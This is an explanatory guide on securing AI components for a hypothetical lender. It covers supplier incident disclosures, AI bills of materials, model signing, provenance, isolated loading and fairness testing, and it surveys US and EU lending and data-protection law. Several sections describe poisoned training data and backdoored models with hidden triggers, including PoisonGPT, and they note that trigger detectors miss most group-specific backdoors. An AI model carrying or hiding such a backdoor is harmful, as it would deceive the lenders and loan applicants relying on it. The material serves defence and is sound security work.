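The lender can reconstruct what happened on its own servers, but it depends on the provider for information about the hosted service that writes its letters. OpenAI's response to an attack in May 2026 is an example of what such a provider may disclose. Within six minutes, the attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of open-source libraries for web applications, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). According to TanStack's timeline, as republished by TraeAI, the attacker had created a disguised copy of the project's repository on 10 May, the day before the release.

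OpenAI published *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* on 13 May 2026. The malware had infected two employees' devices, and the attackers had taken "limited credential material" from some internal code repositories. OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had accessed user data, compromised its production systems or altered its software, and it said outright that customers' passwords and API keys were not affected. It also said the two devices had not yet received a new setting that would have blocked the package because it was so recent.

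A customer can use public records to establish only one of the five times, that of the release. OpenAI did not say when the infection, the theft or its own discovery happened, but all three fell within the roughly two days between the release and its statement. The risk lasted longer because the repositories held the certificates that identify OpenAI's apps as genuine. OpenAI planned to revoke the old macOS certificate on 12 June, a month after the attack, and until then relied on Apple's separate check of new apps to block fakes. *The OpenAI-TanStack incident shows why EU AI Act deployers need supplier-incident evidence* (Sharma) gives the deadline as 26 June, so OpenAI may have extended it. A customer should keep dated copies of such statements, because suppliers revise them.

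A finding of "no evidence" is more reassuring if the search was likely to find something. Suppose a customer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the attackers reached user data. If OpenAI's investigation had a 90% chance of detecting this, finding nothing reduces the customer's estimate to about 1%. If it had only a 50% chance, the estimate is still about 5%. OpenAI said that it had hired an outside forensics firm and reviewed how the stolen credentials might have been used, which suggests a serious search. It did not say which logs it examined or how far back they went, so a customer cannot judge how likely the search was to detect access to user data.

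OpenAI also could not know what had happened at its customers. Sharma points out that a supplier can describe its own environment, but a company that uses the supplier's AI system still has to document what happened in its own. If the invented lender had installed the same TanStack packages on the computers that run its application website, the attacker would have the lender's keys even though OpenAI's statement was accurate.

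The lender would need to search its own build records for the 84 versions. It would also need to ask OpenAI when the malware ran, whether the stolen credentials could open any system that stores customers' requests, and whether the model behind its letters changed during those days. OpenAI's assurance about production systems presumably covers that model, but the statement does not mention model weights or outputs. The lender can check the letters without OpenAI's help by comparing the reasons in each one with those in its own stored decision.

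## What to check before adopting a component

An investigation after an attack depends on facts that the lender can record most easily when it adopts a component, such as which files it installed and how they behaved at the time. The review that produces these records can also keep a tampered component out. The lender should work in this order:

1. List the component and everything it depends on in an *AI bill of materials*, a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software in an AI system, with versions and origins.
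2. Find out who made the component and from what data.
3. Verify its hash, signature and provenance attestation.
4. Inspect its files and any code.
5. Load it on an isolated machine.
6. Test its behaviour.
7. Decide which data, credentials and network addresses it may access.
8. Approve one exact version and keep a private copy.
9. Repeat the checks for every update.

Inspection has to come before loading, because loading a pickle file runs whatever instructions it contains.

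Most of these steps also appear in NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, the New Zealand edition of guidance that the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) first published in October 2025. Seven foreign agencies joined the March 2026 revision, including the US National Security Agency (NSA) but not CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency. The revision added advice on quarantining outside data and testing model performance. The agencies leave each organisation to prioritise the measures according to its own risks.

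### What an AI bill of materials records

Two formats for software bills of materials are in common use. SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, began as a way to record software licences, and version 3.0 added profiles for AI models and datasets. CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP, has an extension for machine learning called ML-BOM. Both can record a component's name, version, supplier, licence and hash, and its links to other components. If a dataset turns out to be poisoned, the lender can search these links for every model trained on it.

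In 2023, CISA stated that software bills of materials should cover AI models and their data, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026). On 12 May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), with CISA, published a voluntary list of the minimum these documents should contain. The entry for a model should include its producer, the hash of its weights and the model it was fine-tuned from. The entry for a dataset should cover where the data came from, how it was collected and labelled, and whether it contains personal information.

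The group also wants each bill to record whether it was made before or after the software was built. A bill made from the lender's source code might list "LiteLLM, any version", while one made from the finished program would list version 1.82.8, even if an agent framework had installed it. Only the second would have shown in March that the lender had the malware. The group adds that a bill does little for security unless a company connects it to vulnerability scanners and security notices.

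*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) tested how much of an AI bill of materials could be filled in from public information. The study ran OWASP's generator on 97,940 Hugging Face models, each with more than 100 downloads.

| Information in the generated bill | Share of models |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73.1% |
| Link to a source-code repository | 58.7% |
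| Datasets | 39.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Link to a research paper | 13.5% |
| Assessment of safety risks | 9.8% |
| Description with real content | 0.2% |

The average bill scored 54 out of 100. This is generous because up to 20 points go to fields the generator can fill in itself, such as the format's name and a serial number. However, the generator probably also misses information that exists, which lowers scores. It found no statement of intended use for any model, although many model pages have one. The study does not show how many publishers supply a bill themselves.

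Among the 82,591 text-generation models, the kind the lender wants, 37.5% had documentation that named a dataset. Only 5.6% had documentation that named a dataset and linked to a paper. Of those, 62% had a description of their technical limitations, compared with 7% of models with neither a named dataset nor a linked paper. A lender with several candidates can use a named dataset and a linked paper as quick signs of careful documentation.

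A model page that names a reputable dataset doesn't prove the model was trained on it, because anyone can type in the name. In a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif points out that SPDX and CycloneDX record a model's history without cryptographically verifying it.

### Hashes and signatures

The lender can calculate a file's hash and compare it with the one the publisher gives. The published hash should come from somewhere other than the download page, since an intruder who can replace the file there can probably replace the hash too. A version number is too vague for this check because one version can include several files, each with its own hash. The malicious LiteLLM release of October, for example, consisted of seven builds for macOS, Linux and Windows, according to the security firm Socket, cited by Help Net Security.

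A model is usually a folder of files, so signing it takes an extra step. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for this in April 2025, as Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, announced. It works as follows:

1. The publisher's tool calculates a hash of every file in the folder and writes the hashes and file names into a list called a manifest, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains.
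2. The publisher signs the manifest.
3. The user's tool recalculates the hashes and checks the signature.
4. It compares the signer with the identity that the user has specified.

The signature covers the configuration as well as the weights, so the check would fail if someone changed config.json, the file through which attackers could exploit the Transformers flaw of May 2026.

The fourth step is easy to neglect. An attacker can sign a tampered model under their own name, and a program that accepts any valid signature will accept it. Researchers at Mithril Security altered an open model, GPT-J, to give false historical facts in response to certain prompts, and uploaded it to Hugging Face. The altered model, PoisonGPT, passed its benchmarks, according to SC Media's *Inside an AI supply chain meltdown*. Google (2023) argued that signatures make such attacks detectable, because the tampered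 copy either fails the check or can be traced to whoever signed it, but this is true only for users who know whose signature to expect.

A signature also reveals nothing about training. A publisher who unknowingly used poisoned loan records will sign the resulting model in good faith.

The evidence of adoption is mainly announcements by companies that helped develop the standard. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025. HiddenLayer says that NVIDIA's catalogue and Google's Kaggle are adopting the standard. OWASP, quoted by SC Media in 2025, warned that most models are unsigned. The lender should therefore expect unsigned models and have a procedure for them.

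### SLSA build levels

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a specification that grades how hard it is to forge a provenance attestation, the record of how a component was built.

| Build level | What the publisher must do | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provide a record of how the component was built | Anyone can write a false record |
| 2 | Use a hosted build service that creates and signs the record | A malicious build step may be able to reach the signing key |
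| 3 | Use a service that also isolates builds and keeps the signing key away from their steps | The service can still build from a malicious source |

A user who required a genuine attestation would have rejected the March upload of LiteLLM. But even a level 3 attestation for the October release would have been genuine, so the user also has to check the name of the source repository.

Applying SLSA to a model is harder, because "building" it means training it. A complete record would cover the training code and every dataset, some of which the publisher may want to keep secret. NCSC-NZ and its partners suggest *reproducible builds*, in which the user rebuilds the component from its parts and checks that the result has the same hash. This is practical for many software libraries but harder for a large model, because the user would need all the training data and a lot of computing power, and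 two training runs rarely produce identical weights.

### Inspecting and loading the files

The simplest rule for model files is to accept only safetensors. An engineer should also read any Python files and check the configuration for the names of other repositories. For a library, the most useful check is to compare the package with its public source code, which would have exposed both LiteLLM attacks. A malware scanner is worth running, but a clean result is weak evidence that a component is safe.

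NCSC-NZ and its partners recommend keeping outside data on an isolated system until automated tests have checked it for malicious content and poisoning. A lender that buys loan records should also compare the default rates by group in those records with the rates in its own. The agencies say attackers are already poisoning AI training data, though they don't name a victim.

They also warn of malware hidden in a model's weights, which ordinary antivirus programs may not scan. The malware does nothing until another program extracts and runs it. The safetensors loader does not do this, so the danger comes from any code supplied with the model.

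The lender should then load the component on a machine with no real credentials and no internet access, and record which files the component opens and which addresses it tries to contact. The lender can also leave a fake cloud key on the machine as bait. This test would probably have caught the malware in LiteLLM 1.82.8, which ran as soon as Python started. It would miss malware that waits a week or first checks whether it is on a production server.

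### Accuracy by group and paired applications

The lender needs test documents for which it knows the correct answers. NCSC-NZ and its partners point out that a comparison is invalid if the reference data is also poisoned, so the documents should not come from the component's supplier.

For a scoring model, the lender compares approval rates and accuracy between groups. For a document reader, it compares how often the model misreads an income and whether the misreadings are too high or too low. Accidental errors should fall on both sides of the true figure. If most of the misread incomes in one group are too low, that is suspicious even when the total number of errors is small.

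These tests miss behaviour that needs a rare trigger. If a share p of ordinary documents contains the trigger, the chance that a test of n documents includes it at least once is:

**P(test includes the trigger)** = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A random test sample of 600 documents has a 99.8% chance of including a trigger found in one document in 100, but only a 6% chance of including one found in one in 10,000. The chance is zero if the trigger appears only in documents the attacker adds it to. Even if the sample includes the trigger, testers may miss it, because six misread payslips could easily pass for ordinary errors.

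Testing with paired applications is a more sensitive way to detect unequal treatment. The lender makes two copies of an application that differ in one detail, such as the applicant's name, and compares the results. Differences in income or debts between the groups therefore cannot affect the comparison.

Suppose the lender runs 300 pairs through the document reader and gets a different income in 12 of them. In 11 of the 12, the copy with a name typical of group B has the lower income. If the name made no difference, each copy would be equally likely to have the lower figure, and the chance of a result this lopsided against B would be:

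**P(at least k of n)** = [C(n, k) + C(n, k + 1) + … + C(n, n)] ÷ 2ⁿ

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k pairs from n. Here the chance is (12 + 1) ÷ 4,096, or 0.3%, so the lender should reject the model or find the cause.

The test covers only the details that the lender thinks of changing. A model might infer the applicant's group from their employer or the language of a bank statement, and changing the name would not reveal this. Changing several details at once can produce applications that no real person would submit, and the model may give odd results on them even if it is not biased.

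### A second model, and searches for triggers

The lender can run the same documents through a model from another maker and examine the cases where the results differ. NCSC-NZ and its partners recommend a broader version, in which a company trains several models on different data and looks for one whose results differ from the others'. They acknowledge that this may cost too much for low-risk uses.

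Unlike the other behavioural tests, comparing the model's output with a second model's can continue after adoption without anyone knowing what the trigger is. If a hidden mark makes the first model read 3,100 as 2,600, a second model without the backdoor will still read 3,100, so the two will disagree on the first affected document.

The comparison won't reveal a fault that both models share, which is most likely if they were derived from the same model. Two models with different names and publishers may be fine-tuned versions of the same base model, so the lender should check their histories in the bill of materials. The second model is also a third-party component and needs its own review.

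Software that searches for triggers is much less dependable, and the standard detectors missed most group-specific backdoors in language models. An easier test is to change the document instead of analysing the model. The lender can blur a payslip slightly, crop its margins or retype its text in a plain layout, then see whether the extracted income changes. These changes may remove a trigger made of faint marks, but they will not remove a trigger phrase that is retyped with the rest of the text. Blurring can also cause extraction errors that have nothing to do with a backdoor.

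### Which checks help against which attacks

In this table, "altered code" means a library that changes documents, scores or cut-offs while the lender's program runs, and "malicious release" means a library that steals credentials or data.

| Check | Malicious release | Unsafe model file | Poisoned data | Altered code | Hidden trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI bill of materials | Detects, once there is a public warning | Detects a risky format, if it lists every file | No help: it names the data but not the errors | Detects, once there is a public warning | No help: it does not cover hidden behaviour |
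| Hash of an approved version | Prevents: a new release has a different hash | Prevents a later swap | No help: the approved file may already be poisoned | Prevents a later swap | No help: the trigger is in the approved weights |
| Signature and provenance | Detects a wrong signer or source | Detects a wrong signer | No help: an honest publisher may sign poisoned data | Detects a wrong signer or source | No help: signing comes after training |
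| Inspection | Detects code missing from the public source | Prevents, if the lender accepts only safetensors and no custom code | Detects unusual default rates | Detects code missing from the public source | No help: the weights are unreadable |
| Isolated loading | Detects malware that acts at once | Detects malware that acts at once | No help: the data runs no code | No help: the code may wait for real applications | No help: the model loads normally |
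| Tests by group | No help: theft leaves decisions unchanged | No help: the model may work normally | Detects a large enough gap | Detects, if the test covers the whole service | No help: the test usually lacks the trigger |
| Paired applications | No help: theft leaves decisions unchanged | No help: the model may work normally | Detects, if the changed detail affects the result | Detects, if the test covers the whole service | No help, unless the documents contain the trigger |
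| Independent model | No help: theft leaves decisions unchanged | No help: the model may work normally | Detects, if its training data was different | Detects, if it runs in a separate program | Detects when the trigger appears in live use |
| Search for triggers | No help: there is no trigger | No help: there is no trigger | No help: the bias needs no trigger | No help: it examines only the model | Detects some, but missed most group-specific ones |
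| Limited access | Prevents theft of anything out of reach | Prevents theft of anything out of reach | No help: the harm is in the output | No help: the code changes data it has to handle | No help: the harm is in the output |
| Delay before updating | Prevents, if others find the malware first | Prevents, if others find the malware first | No help: a few days rarely reveal it | Little help: the change may go unnoticed | No help: a few days rarely reveal it |

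Security checks such as hashes, signatures and isolation give a company good protection against theft but almost none against biased output, while the reverse is true of fairness tests. In many companies different teams run these two kinds of checks, so somebody has to make sure that both teams examine the same file.

### How long to wait before updating

Some installers can ignore any version younger than a set age. A one-day delay would have kept out both malicious LiteLLM releases, because PyPI offered the March versions for about two and a half hours and the October version for less than two. Without a delay, a lender that rebuilt its software once a day at a random time would have had about an 11% chance of installing the malware in March and 7% in October, and one that rebuilt every hour would have installed it both times.

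Delaying updates also delays security fixes. A lender that waited a month to fix LiteLLM's SQL flaw would have left its gateway open to attack for that month. LiteLLM has warned that attackers use AI agents to exploit public fixes, which makes long delays more dangerous than they used to be.

Most of the benefit of waiting to adopt a new release seems to come on the first day. The malicious releases of Nx, Trivy and LiteLLM whose timing was reported were all gone within ten hours. Waiting 30 days would have stopped no more of them than waiting one day, and would have added 29 days of exposure to known flaws. However, these attacks were noticed quickly. Code that altered a few credit scores could easily go undetected for more than a month.

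A delay also helps only if someone else examines the new version first. In March, a user found the problem after their computer crashed, and the discovery might have taken longer if everyone had waited. In October, security firms spotted the malware almost at once, without needing a lender to install it. A delay is therefore better protection for popular packages, which these firms watch closely, than for obscure ones.

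A delay of one to three days for routine updates is a reasonable compromise. For a serious flaw that outsiders can reach, the lender should review the fix immediately and install it as soon as it passes. It should not skip the review, because an attacker can describe a malicious version as an urgent security fix. If the gateway accepts connections only from the lender's own network, the lender can usually wait longer.

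A lender that pins a component's version also needs a private copy of that version. After the March attack, PyPI quarantined the whole LiteLLM package, so for a time nobody could download any version, according to HackerNoon's *I spent 48 hours responding to the LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026). During the quarantine, a lender that had pinned a safe version but kept no copy could not have rebuilt its gateway from PyPI.

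### Questionnaires and certificates

Many companies send a new supplier a security questionnaire or ask for a certificate from an outside auditor. Both describe the supplier's procedures, usually over a past period, but neither involves inspecting the file the customer installs.

In early October, LiteLLM could truthfully have told a customer that it signed its images, used trusted publishing and required approval from an account tied to one office laptop. Those answers would not have revealed the unrevoked master key behind the malicious release later that month.

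Questions are still useful for things that no file can reveal, such as where training data came from, who labelled it, and how soon the supplier reports an incident. NCSC-NZ and its partners list a key question for each risk, for example "How do you verify that a saved model is not compromised?" A supplier can answer that with a well-written paragraph about its procedures. The lender learns more if it asks for something it can check:

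| Instead of asking | Ask for |
|---|---|
| Do you sign your releases? | The exact identity that signs them |
| Is your build process secure? | The repository and workflow that the attestation should name |
| Do you check your training data? | The default rate by group in each source |
| Do you tell customers about incidents? | The dated notices from the last incident |

The first two answers can go into the program that checks each new version. The program then rejects any later release that has a different signer or source, without anyone having to consult the questionnaire.

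### Hosted models

With a hosted model, the lender has no file to hash, inspect or load in isolation. It can ask the provider for a bill of materials, but cannot compare the bill with what is running. Choosing a dated version instead of "latest" helps if the provider keeps its promise not to change that version. Sharif states that no production system signs each answer to tie it to a particular model version. His draft proposes a way to do this, but it is not a standard.

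The lender can still test the component and control what it sends. It can send the same 50 invented cases every morning and investigate if the answers change noticeably. This will often reveal that the provider has changed its model, but it won't detect an attacker who alters only certain real requests.

The service that drafts the lender's letters is easier to check than most, because the lender's own program can hold back any letter that differs from the stored decision. If a service calculated credit scores, the lender would have no stored result to compare them with, which is a good reason to keep scoring on the lender's own servers.

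### The document reader goes through the review

The lender now wants to replace its document reader with a newer downloaded model. The model and all the results below are invented.

The lender records every file in the repository in its bill of materials, along with the base model and the version of Transformers that will load the files. The nine files are four safetensors files containing the weights, an older pickle copy of the same weights, config.json, two tokenizer files and one Python file.

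**Origin.** A small software firm fine-tuned the reader from a well-known open model. The reader's page lists two public datasets and some "internal documents". When the lender asks about the documents, the firm says a contractor labelled 40,000 payslips. The lender cannot check this, so it records the source as unverified and relies more on its behavioural tests.

**Verification.** The model has no signature or provenance attestation. The lender downloads one fixed commit, calculates the files' hashes, and phones the firm to confirm them, using a number from the company register instead of the model's page. The hashes match, which is good evidence that these are the files the firm meant to publish.

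During inspection, the lender deletes the pickle copy of the model's weights. It also deletes the Python file and leaves `trust_remote_code` off, because the Transformers library already supports this kind of model. An engineer checks `config.json` and finds no reference to another repository.

**Isolated loading.** The model passes if it starts on a machine without network access and opens no files outside its own folder, and if nothing accesses the fake cloud key planted on the machine as a test.

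To test the component, the lender creates 600 payslips in the layouts of the ten payroll programs its applicants use most. Half have names and addresses typical of group A, and the other half have ones typical of group B.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Misread incomes, group A | 6 of 300 (2.0%) |
| Misread incomes, group B | 8 of 300 (2.7%) |
| 300 pairs with only the name and address changed | 9 pairs differ, and the B copy has the lower income in 5 |
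| Comparison with a second model | 24 disagreements in 600; the new reader is wrong in 13 and the second model in 11 |

The difference between the groups could easily be due to chance (z is about 0.5), and so could the result for the pairs. The comparison with the second model found 13 of the new reader's 14 mistakes. It missed the other because both models misread a blurred payslip in the same way.

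**Access.** The document reader receives one document at a time and returns the income, rent, debts and length of employment. It has no tools, database password or network connection.

**Approval.** The lender records the commit, hashes and test results, and stores a private copy of the approved files. Since none of the tests could rule out a hidden trigger, it requires the second model to read every application in live use as well, and an employee to settle any disagreement before scoring. At the rate in the test, the employee would review 40 applications a day, which would take two hours at three minutes each. If a backdoor misread another 16 payslips a day, the total would rise to about 56, and the employee would correct the misread incomes before anyone lost a loan.

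**Updates.** Three months later the firm publishes a version that it says makes fewer mistakes. The lender repeats the review with the same 600 payslips and some new ones, and keeps using the approved copy until the new version passes.

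## Legal duties and supplier contracts

An applicant deals with the lender and has probably never heard of the firm that made the lender's document reader. US and EU law broadly reflect this by holding the lender responsible to the applicant, even if the fault began with a supplier. The lender can then try to recover its losses from the supplier. Its chances depend largely on the contract, and for many components the only contract is a licence that excludes all liability.

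### Unintended discrimination under US law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and its detailed rules, Regulation B, forbid creditors from discriminating on grounds such as race, sex, religion or age. A creditor is someone who regularly takes part in credit decisions. The maker of a document reader is not a creditor by this definition, so an applicant's ECOA claim is normally against the lender alone.

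CFPB's *§ 1002.16 Enforcement, penalties and liabilities*, part of Regulation B, allows applicants to claim their actual losses and punitive damages of up to $10,000 each, and generally gives them five years to sue. In a class action, the maximum for punitive damages is $500,000 or 1% of the creditor's net worth, whichever is less. If the invented lender in the two-week backdoor example had a net worth of $30 million, the maximum would be $300,000, or about $1,300 for each of the 227 people it wrongly refused.

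For decades, applicants could also bring disparate-impact claims under the "effects test" in Regulation B, without proving that anyone meant to discriminate. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the regulation, removed the test in a rule published on 22 April 2026. CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise liability for unintended disparate effects. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) expects the change to matter most for credit cards, car finance and personal loans, because the Fair Housing Act still covers home loans.

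Under the new rule, a federal claim would probably fail in the earlier example, where a library changed the default for missing months of residence, because the change applied to both groups and harmed group B more only as a side effect. A backdoor that infers an applicant's group from their name and refuses only group B is harder to classify. National Law Review's *ECOA's Safe Harbor* points out that the amendments did not change the law on disparate treatment or on discrimination through proxies. The official commentary has long treated disparate treatment as illegal even without conscious intent. The lender would reply that someone else intended the discrimination, and it is unclear who would win.

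The rule may not last. Four organisations, including the National Fair Housing Alliance, sued in Washington on 27 May, and two more, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers, sued in Massachusetts on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The Washington plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while it decides, according to Consumer Finance Monitor, so the rule has applied since 21 July. The CFPB was defending it in November (Perera, 2026, *CFPB Says Anti-Bias Rule Rollback Tracks Fair Lending Law*). The last brief is due on 12 January 2027.

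If the courts strike the rule down, ECOA still protects creditors for actions they took in good-faith conformity with the rule while it was in force. National Law Review considers this defence substantial but untested, because the new rule gives creditors no steps to follow, which makes the meaning of "conformity" uncertain. State law is a more immediate concern because the federal rule leaves state laws on disparate impact unchanged. Consumer Finance Monitor singles out New Jersey among the states that recognise such claims. The lender should keep measuring its approval gaps in any case, since they are also one of the few signs of poisoned data.

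### Explaining a refusal by a tampered model

A US lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. After a refusal, it must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

In 2022 the CFPB issued a circular on how the duty to give accurate reasons for credit decisions applies to complex algorithms. Under the circular, as Krieg DeVault summarises it, a creditor could not excuse itself by claiming that its technology was too opaque to understand. The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, along with another on data security (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). The duty survives because it comes from the regulation. NCLC (2025), a consumer-law group, argues that lawyers can still use withdrawn guidance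 in court.

After tampering, a letter can satisfy the wording of the rule and still mislead the applicant:

| What the tampering does | Likely reason in the letter | Is it accurate? |
|---|---|---|
| The gateway changes an income from 3,100 to 2,600 | Income | It names the factor scored, but the figure was false |
| A library enters 0 months of residence where the figure is missing | Length of residence | It names the factor scored, but the lender had no figure |
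| A library raises the cut-off for certain addresses | The applicant's weakest factors | Probably not, because the address decided the outcome |
| A backdoor rejects a genuine payslip | Income not verified | No, because the hidden trigger decided the outcome |

The second case is especially awkward because an applicant who left the field empty would have no indication that the lender had treated them as having just moved in. The commentary allows a creditor to give "length of residence" as the reason without explaining how it counted against the applicant. It also forbids giving missing information as the reason if the creditor had enough data to decide.

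Regulation B excuses a wrong notice that results from an "inadvertent error". Under the definition Rogers Towers quotes, the creditor must show that the error was mechanical, electronic or clerical, was unintentional, and happened despite procedures reasonably designed to prevent it. Records from the lender's review of the component would help show that it had such procedures. The CFPB's examples include computer malfunction but not sabotage, so it is uncertain whether a court would treat an outsider's deliberate attack as an inadvertent error. The lender must also correct the notice as soon as possible after discovering the error. The excuse applies to the rules on notices and certain records, but not to the general ban on discrimination.

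If the hosted service put false reasons in the letter, the lender might try another defence. The commentary protects a creditor that gave a third party accurate information for a notice and had reasonable procedures to prevent violations. But that passage concerns applications submitted through a third party, such as a car dealer who arranges finance, so it may not protect a lender whose supplier only drafts letters.

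### Guidance for US banks

If the lender is a bank, US federal guidance on third parties also applies. The Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued it jointly in June 2023. Under the guidance, a bank that gives work to a supplier remains responsible for ensuring that the work is done safely and lawfully. The guidance covers planning, due diligence, contract negotiation, monitoring and termination, with most attention to critical activities. It applies to business arrangements "by contract or otherwise", which might include the use of a free library, although downloading a file is not a typical business arrangement. The agencies have since rewritten related guidance, so a bank should confirm the current text with its supervisor.

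The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued on 17 April, replaced SR 11-7, which had guided banks' testing and control of models since 2011. The new guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

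The revised guidance on model risk management is softer than the version it replaced. The FDIC says non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", according to Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026). Supervisors can still object when poor risk management leads to unsafe practices or breaches of law, as KPMG's *Model Risk Management* explains.

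The guidance also leaves out generative AI and AI agents, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. At the lender, it would cover the scoring model but not the language models that read payslips and draft letters. This exclusion is odd, because an applicant is as badly off when the document reader records half their income as when the scoring model marks them down. The agencies plan to ask for comments on AI models, including generative ones.

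### Data protection and automated decisions in the EU

If the lender operates in the EU instead, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats it as a *controller*, which decides why and how to use personal data. The hosted service that drafts its letters is a *processor*, which handles the data on the lender's behalf. Article 28 requires a written contract that obliges the processor to follow the lender's instructions, keep the data secure, get permission for subcontractors, allow audits, and delete or return the data when the service ends.

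The publisher of a software library is usually neither a controller nor a processor under the GDPR, because it never handles the lender's data. A malicious release can therefore expose every applicant's file without the publisher breaching any GDPR duty to the applicants.

Applicants can claim compensation from the lender unless the lender proves that it was in no way responsible. In a 2023 case about a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the controller must prove its security was appropriate, although a successful attack does not by itself prove that security was inadequate. The controller also cannot escape liability merely because criminals caused the damage. The court accepted that a well-founded fear of misuse can count as damage.

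Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that seriously affect a person. A company may make such decisions if a contract with the person requires it, if a law permits it, or if the person explicitly agrees. When the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can also ask for a human to review the decision.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice applied this to credit scores. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA disclosed the score and the general method but kept the weight of each factor secret, and argued that its clients made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency would owe the applicant no explanation, and the lender might be unable to give one.

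The hypothetical lender calculates its own scores, so Article 22 applies to it directly if no person really decides. The employee who settles disagreements about incomes before scoring does not change that, because the employee never decides on the loan. If the lender bought finished scores from a hosted service, the SCHUFA ruling would probably cover the service too. It probably would not cover the maker of a downloaded model, because the maker never calculates anyone's score.

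### DORA and the AI Act

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to EU banks, payment firms, insurers and several other types of financial firm since 17 January 2025. It does not generally cover lenders that take no deposits, so the lender would have to check which licence it holds. A firm under DORA stays fully responsible for work it gives to technology suppliers and has to keep a register of its contracts with them. If a service supports a critical or important function, as loan scoring probably does, the contract must include audit rights and a transition period when the contract ends.

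These terms apply only when a supplier has signed a contract. A free library has no such supplier, but the detailed rules under DORA still require firms to track the open-source libraries in their important services.

The AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Providers of such systems will have to protect them against poisoned data and tampered pre-trained components. They will also need written agreements requiring component suppliers to provide the necessary information and technical help. A lender that builds its own scoring system counts as the provider. Suppliers who publish components under a free and open-source licence are exempt from this requirement, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

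The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, so none binds the lender in December 2026. Even after that date, the Act's exception for fraud detection may exempt a model that only sorts payslips into "genuine" and "suspect", although its mistakes can also lead the lender to refuse people loans.

### Stolen files: whom to tell, and when

| Who must be told | By whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
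| US banking supervisor | A bank | 36 hours after it determines that the incident has materially disrupted its business, or is likely to |
| US Federal Trade Commission | A non-bank lender | 30 days after discovery, if unencrypted data of at least 500 people is involved |
| US customers | The lender | Set by state law, for example 30 days in New York and California |
| EU data protection authority | The controller | 72 hours after becoming aware, unless a risk to people is unlikely |
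| EU customers | The controller | Without undue delay, if the risk to them is high |
| EU financial supervisor | A firm under DORA | For a major incident, 4 hours after classifying it and at most 24 hours after becoming aware |

In the earlier timeline, the lender's engineer found the October release of LiteLLM at 09:00 on a Thursday. Suppose the lender immediately has evidence that personal data was taken, and judges the incident serious at 14:00. A firm under DORA would have to send its first report by 18:00 that day. A US bank whose business was at risk would have until 02:00 on Saturday, and the GDPR deadline would be 09:00 on Sunday.

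The lender will not know much by then, but the GDPR allows it to send details in stages. The 72 hours begin when the lender becomes aware of the breach, though that moment is less clear. EU data protection authorities count a controller as aware once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. If malware copied only the keys to a model provider, the lender might not have that certainty at first, but it has to investigate promptly. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports only for high-risk breaches, but the 72-hour rule applies unless the EU adopts that change.

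Missing logs can add to the lender's duties. Under the Federal Trade Commission's rule, a lender that finds unauthorised access to unencrypted customer data must presume that the intruder took it, unless reliable evidence shows otherwise. The lender might have to report all 1.1 million stored applications because it has no database history.

A supplier's duty to warn the lender is vaguer. The GDPR requires a processor to do so "without undue delay" but sets no number of hours. A US bank's service provider must report serious disruptions lasting four hours or more, but data theft that goes unnoticed may not disrupt service at all.

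### Wrongful refusals

Lawmakers designed most of these reporting rules with stolen or unavailable data in mind, but the GDPR's definition of a breach also includes unlawful alteration of personal data. If a tampered gateway changed incomes on payslips, the lender would probably have to report it within 72 hours and tell the applicants too, since they had lost loans. It is less clear whether these duties would apply if the lender trained its scoring model on falsified records about other people, because the applicants' own data would be intact even though the decisions about them were wrong.

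An EU applicant can also ask how the lender reached an automated decision. In February 2025, in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, the Court of Justice required an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied. A lender whose model contains a backdoor cannot give this explanation until it finds the backdoor.

In the United States, no general federal rule requires a lender to report wrongful refusals to a regulator, though it has to correct the refusal notices. Regulation B requires the lender to keep consumer applications for 25 months, but applicants have five years to sue. A lender that deleted the original uploads after 25 months could not rescore them to answer a later claim.

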